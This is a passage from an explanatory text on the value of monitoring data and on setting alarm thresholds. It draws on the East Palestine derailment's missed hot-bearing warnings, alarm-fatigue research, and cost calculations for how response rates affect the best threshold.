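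Kamariotis and colleagues reply that basing decisions on data matters more than an exact value, and that even an inaccurate model can help compare options. The first point is weak for an owner deciding whether to spend €40,000. The second is stronger, although the ranking of options can also change with the assumed deterioration rate. In the truss study, the best year to monitor was 19 with slow deterioration, 14 with medium and 8 with fast. An owner should repeat the calculation over the plausible range of deterioration rates and costs. If monitoring pays throughout that range, the exact value does not matter. If it pays only at one end, the owner knows which assumption to investigate.

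Monitoring also has to be compared with what the owner does now, which usually includes inspections. *A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring* (2025) compares strain sensors with traditional on-site inspections for corroding ship hulls.

### When data make things worse

Before counting its price, information never has negative value for a single owner who updates probabilities correctly and then takes the cheapest action. That owner can always ignore the data and do what would have been best without them. In practice, any of these conditions may fail.

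Monitoring is worth less if the people who receive the data cannot or will not act on them. If regulations require an inspection every two years whatever the sensors show, monitoring cannot save the cost of that inspection. In the threshold example, the value would fall from 6,740 to about 5,370 if staff ignored one alarm in five at random.

Bolognani and colleagues examine what happens when one person buys the monitoring system and another uses it. If their attitudes to risk differ, the two can reasonably choose different actions from the same data, and the system's value to the buyer can be negative. In the version of the threshold example where damage is present in 0.1 per cent of decisions, an owner who minimises expected cost would gain about 280 per decision from using the sensors. A more cautious manager acts whenever the probability of damage exceeds 0.2 per cent. Without data, both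 would do nothing, but with data the manager acts on 9 per cent of healthy readings. At the owner's prices, the manager's use of the sensors causes a loss of about 150 per decision, so the owner would pay to prevent it. Because the manager is also acting reasonably, the two need to agree on a threshold before the owner buys the system.

False confidence can cause much larger losses. Suppose damage is present in 10 per cent of decisions. Without sensors, the owner responds every time, at an expected cost of 14,000. The owner then installs sensors with a three-sigma alarm and responds only when it sounds. There are almost no false alarms, but the system misses 84 per cent of the damage, and the expected cost rises to about 89,100. The readings are as informative as before, and with the right alarm threshold they would have saved 2,400 per decision. The owner instead loses 75,000 by treating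 the absence of an alarm as proof that the structure is sound.

One safeguard is to phase the monitoring in. Kamariotis and colleagues suggest simulating intermediate strategies that combine visual inspections with monitoring, adopting one of them, and relying more on the sensors only as field results justify it. The owner pays for both inspections and monitoring at first, so the early savings will be smaller than those calculated for an immediate switch.

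## Getting warnings acted on

A monitoring system helps only if someone acts on its warnings in time. In the February 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, for example, the detectors worked as designed and the software issued an alert 40 minutes before the accident, but nobody told the crew.

### A bearing on the 23rd car

A wheel bearing overheated and failed on Norfolk Southern's train 32N, which was hauling 149 freight cars. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. A fire started, and about 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Three days later, a contractor deliberately breached and burned five tank cars of vinyl chloride. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, judged that step unnecessary in *Failed Wheel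 Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024).

American railways place hot bearing detectors beside the track. These infrared sensors measure the bearings at both ends of every axle as a train passes, and the software compares each reading with the air temperature. A sound bearing typically runs 20 to 25°F above it. These are the readings for the bearing that failed:

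| Time | Place | Above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45 to 7:13 pm | Eight detectors | 21 to 44°F | No alert |
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | Low-priority alert to an analyst |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | Alarm to the crew |
| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | – | Derailment |

The railway's threshold for stopping a train to inspect a bearing was 170°F. The two investigations differ on who would have received that alarm. NTSB's *East Palestine Safety Recommendations* (2025), which reprints parts of the accident report, says that 170°F triggered a broadcast to the crew. FRA puts that level at 200°F and says readings between 170 and 200°F went only to the analyst. The Salem reading was far below both temperatures.

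The crew got the warning about a minute before the derailment. The bearing passed the last detector at 8:52:45, and the recorded warning reached the cab 34 seconds later. The engineer was already braking for a red signal, but the bearing failed before the train could stop.

### Why the Salem reading was too low

A security camera at Salem filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed, so part of the bearing was much hotter than 103°F above the air temperature. (The railway did not own the camera and could not see the footage.) Yet FRA, the railway and the manufacturer tested the detectors afterwards and found them working as intended.

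The detector was aimed at the inner edge of the bearing's outer shell, where parts of the car are less likely to block the view. Heat takes time to spread through the metal, so the inner edge can be cooler than the outer edge or the inside. The NTSB concludes that this limit is inherent in the design of current detectors and freight cars.

Because heat takes time to reach the outside of a bearing, the error in a reading taken there depends on how fast the bearing is heating. Suppose the outside follows the inside ten minutes late. The reading is then correct for a bearing at a steady temperature, but 50°F too low for one that is heating by 5°F a minute. The railway could make up for a constant error by lowering its threshold by the same amount, but this error is largest for the bearings that are failing fastest. The threshold should therefore depend on how quickly a bearing is heating as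 well as on its latest temperature.

Detector spacing made the problem worse. Salem is 10.8 miles beyond Sebring, but East Palestine is another 19.2 miles beyond Salem. An extra detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine would have read about 178°F if the temperature rose by the same number of degrees each mile, or 161°F if it rose by the same percentage each mile, so its reading might still have been below the 170°F threshold.

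### An alert that required no action

Norfolk Southern's software identified the jump at Salem as a temperature spike and sent a "non-critical" alert to the company's help desk. One analyst, working from home on a 12-hour shift, monitored the alerts for the entire network. The analyst was dealing with three critical alerts on other trains and did not notice this one.

More staff alone would not necessarily have prevented the accident. NTSB found that it would have made no difference if the analyst had seen the alert immediately, because the railway's procedures called only for monitoring the bearing at later detectors. FRA reports that the analyst was also supposed to talk to the crew, but the procedures set no deadline and included no process for passing on an unanswered alert. The railway required an inspection only after a different alert, which was based on a trend over several detectors.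 FRA lists both the procedures and the staffing as possible contributing factors.

The crew could have stopped the train in time if somebody had told them about the fire, according to The Vindicator's *Hot wheel bearing caused derailment, NTSB reports* (2024). They had about 40 minutes and 19 miles left before the derailment.

Staffing matters more once an alert requires action. Suppose alerts arrive at random, two an hour on average, and each takes an average of 20 minutes to handle, with wide variation. A single analyst is busy only two-thirds of the time, yet by the standard queueing formula an alert waits 40 minutes on average before the analyst starts on it. Low-priority alerts wait longer. A second analyst would cut the average wait to two and a half minutes.

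### What stopping for a spike would cost

The nine readings before Salem average 36°F, with a standard deviation of about 9°F. The Salem reading was about 7.5 standard deviations above that average, so a three-sigma limit of about 63°F would easily have caught it. Such a limit allows for measurement error by comparing the bearing with its own past readings, so a constant bias cancels out.

However, a three-sigma limit would stop far too many trains. A train of 149 cars with eight bearings each has about 1,190 bearings, which produce some 13,100 readings as they pass 11 detectors. Even if healthy readings followed a bell curve, about 18 of them would exceed the limit on every trip.

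A rule that stops trains only for a jump as large as the one at Salem would be more practical. Suppose one healthy reading in a million shows such a jump, from causes such as a dragging brake or strong sunlight. About one trip in 76 would then include a needless stop. A railway with 1,000 such trips a day would make about 4,800 needless stops a year, costing $48 million at $10,000 each. If a derailment costs $20 million on average, the rule pays for itself only if it prevents at least 2.4 derailments a year.

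The result depends heavily on the first response. If the crew could slow down and check for smoke for $1,000, preventing one derailment every four years would be enough. The railway would also need to know the real rate of false spikes, which it could find by running the rule on past readings.

### Thresholds, research and Congress

In July 2024, NTSB asked FRA to research how well current detectors work, publish the results and identify minimum standards. It also asked FRA to then use the research to set alarm thresholds, maximum distances between detectors, and rules for how railways respond to alerts. NTSB did not propose a lower threshold. In February 2025, the research recommendation was still open, and FRA had given only an initial response.

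There was little basis for choosing a number without that research. A representative of the Association of American Railroads (AAR) testified that the industry's definition of an overheated bearing determines when a railway can bill the car's owner for a repair. Each railway chose its own alarm thresholds based on its experience balancing failures against unnecessary stops.

In AAR's *Freight Railroads Announce Key Safety Measures in Drive to Zero Accidents*, published within weeks of the accident, the largest railways promised about 1,000 new detectors, shared trend analysis, and a stop and inspection whenever a reading is more than 170°F above the air temperature. That threshold would not have stopped train 32N at Salem, where the reading was 103°F above the air temperature.

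AAR also now requires a railway to remove a car from service at a reading of 170°F, down from 200°F, if the bearing is hotter than others. AAR's *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026) explains that this condition avoids "excessive false positives", because sound bearings can get hot in sunny weather. The fact sheet dates the change to July 2025, but Progressive Railroading dates it to July 2023.

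The change most relevant to the Salem reading is that the six largest railways now all use a common algorithm for detecting trends, alongside their own. AAR gives no figures for the common algorithm's false alarms or missed bearings, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have stopped the train.

There were still no federal standards by the autumn of 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the government neither requires railways to use these detectors nor says when a train must stop. The proposed Act would require detectors every 15 miles on average, compared with a voluntary average of 25. But the three detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine were already 15 miles apart on average, so the requirement might not have changed anything there. A maximum distance between detectors, as the NTSB recommends, would be more useful. The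 Act would also let the government order railways to stop trains after certain warnings, which addresses the gap in the procedures more directly.

A House committee added the Act to a larger transport bill in May 2026 (Progressive Railroading, *House T&I committee approves BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). That bill had stalled by June (Bloomberg Government, *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing*, 2026). In July, the chair of a Senate committee was leaning against attaching the rail measure to a temporary extension of existing law (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, 2026). Congress then extended transport programmes only until 11 December (APTA, *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension*, 2026). AAR opposes the Act, arguing that recent safety gains did not come from "static federal mandates"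 (FreightWaves, *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*).

### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

At East Palestine, the analyst was busy with more urgent alerts, and neither investigation found that distrust of alarms played a part. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling the accident an example of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because too many earlier alarms were false.

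Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. Some had an aid prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses. The aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent). The aid prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding when the aid sounds an alarm), and it harmed overall performance more. This is probably because people who distrust an aid's alarms also start to doubt its silence, so they spend more time checking for themselves.

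People may also respond to only some alarms when they should respond to all of them. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter. This would be a poor strategy in the earlier threshold example, where every alarm was worth answering.

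*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies and found that an aid with a reliability below about 70 per cent was worse than no aid. That figure is not a suitable target for an alarm's precision, because faults are much more common in these experiments than on real bridges. Reliability also counts correct silences along with correct alarms, so it has the same weakness as accuracy.

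Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found more deaths in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Because the study compared different places, other differences between them could explain part of the effect.

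Air traffic controllers behaved differently. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts about aircraft on converging paths, of which 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

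This may be because controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge each alert for themselves, whereas a bridge manager cannot see a crack inside a truss. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms are most damaging when people have no other information to judge by. However, none tested bridge managers or maintenance planners over several years, with faults as rare as they are in service.

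Aircraft maintenance organisations now face this problem. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that they were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, warns that keeping outdated alerts can cause "operator fatigue and distrust". Neither source measures how much less airlines respond to alerts as a result. Needless removals also cost money directly, as the no-fault-found figures showed.

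### Graded warnings and displayed probabilities

Graded alarms have several levels of warning instead of one. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared them with ordinary alarms. Participants who received graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often, and did better at both the alarm task and a second task. They did best when they could also check an alert against the underlying data.

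Norfolk Southern's system already had graded warnings, and the lower grade contributed to the delay. A lower-level warning should still require action, though a less drastic one. For a temperature spike, a rule could require the analyst to call the crew within five minutes, and the software to radio the crew automatically if the analyst has not acknowledged the alert by then.

Showing the probability of damage helps staff who cannot respond to every alarm. In the earlier threshold example, the cheapest threshold produces alarms at about 17 in 100 decisions, and 19 in 20 of those alarms are false. Suppose the staff can respond at only 5 in every 100 decisions. If all alarms look the same and they choose among them at random, the expected cost is about 8,450 per decision. If the display lets them pick the alarms most likely to indicate real damage, the expected cost falls to about 4,760 with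 the same sensors and the same number of responses.

This gain depends only on the ranking being right. Staff who use the displayed probability to decide whether to act also need it to be calibrated. If the display repeatedly gave a 50 per cent chance of damage when the true frequency was 5 per cent, they would probably stop trusting it, as they do after false alarms.

### Who can stop the train

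Somebody must have the authority to act on a warning, and must know what to do if an inspection finds nothing. Trains' *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings* describes two other Norfolk Southern derailments, at Warner Robins in Georgia and Sandusky in Ohio. In both cases, a detector warned of an overheated bearing and the crew stopped and inspected it. They were then told to continue without removing the vehicle, and the train later derailed.

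A trackside inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault, but may not lower it enough to justify keeping the car in the train. Suppose an alarm means a 15 per cent chance that the bearing is failing, and the crew would notice 70 per cent of failing bearings. If they find nothing, the chance is still 5 per cent. With the costs used above, $10,000 for removing the car and $20 million for a derailment, the break-even probability is 0.05 per cent, so the crew should still remove the car.

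A railway can work out this rule in advance and give a named person on each shift the authority to apply it, so nobody has to argue for a delay while a train is waiting. FRA has also urged railways to assign enough staff to monitor the detectors and to share readings when a train moves from one railway to another, as Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* reports. The evidence for these measures comes from accident investigations, which show how particular warnings failed but not how many accidents a change in authority or staffing would prevent.

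### Limits on alarm rates

Oil refineries and chemical plants faced this problem earlier, because digital control systems made adding another alarm almost free. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994.

Alarm management in these industries is now guided by ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends keeping floods to less than 1 per cent of the time. It also suggests giving about 80 per cent of alarms low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high, so that high-priority alarms stand out.

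ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. The Salem alert hardly met this definition, since the procedures set no time for a response. A designer who applies the definition strictly must write down the required action before adding an alarm, and drop the alarm if no action is required.

The numerical limits are rules of thumb from control rooms, where an operator can often respond in a minute or two by adjusting a valve. They would be far too high for a bridge owner who has to send out inspectors. That owner should start from the number of inspections the team can make. If the team can make two a week and the network has 500 sensors, each producing one decision a day, the probability of false alarm (PFA) per decision cannot exceed about 0.06 per cent, even if the team uses every inspection on false alarms.

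An owner who meets such a limit by raising every threshold will miss more damage, so it is better to first try the remedies described earlier, such as temperature correction and cumulative sums.

### Recording what happened to each alarm

Sindewald and colleagues recommend tracking each type of alert from introduction to retirement. They count how many alerts it produces per flight and how many of those the airline acts on. If airlines often reject an alert or let it expire, it is probably performing badly, so engineers examine it more closely and calculate its precision and recall.

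This is an easy way to search a catalogue of thousands of alerts, but it measures whether airlines act on alerts rather than whether the alerts are correct. Sindewald and colleagues recognise that an airline may let a good alert expire because it has no spare part. An airline may also reject a true alert because it distrusts the system, and if engineers then retire the alert, they lose a useful warning. The log should therefore record what mechanics found as well as whether they acted. Engineers should also follow up a random sample of rejected alerts, and compare later failures with the log to find faults that raised no alert.

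The paper's example is a valve that regulates cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers developed an alert for a torn seal, first using flight recordings that took a day or two to arrive and later using real-time data. The supplier then modified the valve, which made the alert obsolete on aircraft with the new version. Boeing is suppressing the alert for airlines that report the modification, but the process has taken many years. Without a record of which aircraft have the new valve, the old alert would keep producing warnings about a fault that has become much rarer.

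Sindewald and colleagues give no figures on whether this approach has increased response rates or reduced failures. They leave that to future work.

### How lost response changes the threshold

In the threshold example, if r is the share of alarms that staff respond to, the expected cost per decision is

10,500 − r × (10,000 × POD − 9,900 × PFA),

where 10,500 is the cost without any alarms and POD is the probability of detection. If staff ignore a fixed share of alarms at random, r is constant. The best threshold is then still 0.995, because the same value maximises the part in brackets. The owner loses money but cannot recover any of it by moving the threshold.

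The threshold should move only if the response rate depends on it. Suppose staff behave like most of the participants in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, and respond to a share of alarms equal to the precision:

| Threshold | Share of alarms answered | Cost with that response | Cost with full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 5% | 10,150 | 3,660 |
| 1.645 | 11% | 9,830 | 4,610 |
| 2.5 | 33% | 9,490 | 7,480 |
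| 3 | 54% | 9,650 | 8,930 |

The threshold that minimizes cost rises from 0.995 to about 2.5, because a higher threshold gives fewer but more credible alarms. Even at that threshold, the system saves only about 1,000 per decision, compared with 6,840 at the original threshold when every alarm is acted on.

An owner should therefore use the log to estimate the response rate at two or more thresholds before moving the threshold permanently. Some of this evidence can come from periods when the false-alarm rate changed for other reasons, such as a sensor replacement. If the response rate hardly changes with the alarm rate, raising the threshold will only add missed damage. If it falls sharply as alarms become more frequent, the owner can raise the threshold, but in this example getting staff to answer every alarm at the lower threshold is worth up to 5,800 more per decision. The owner could spend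 several thousand per decision on extra staff or quicker checks to achieve this and still come out ahead.
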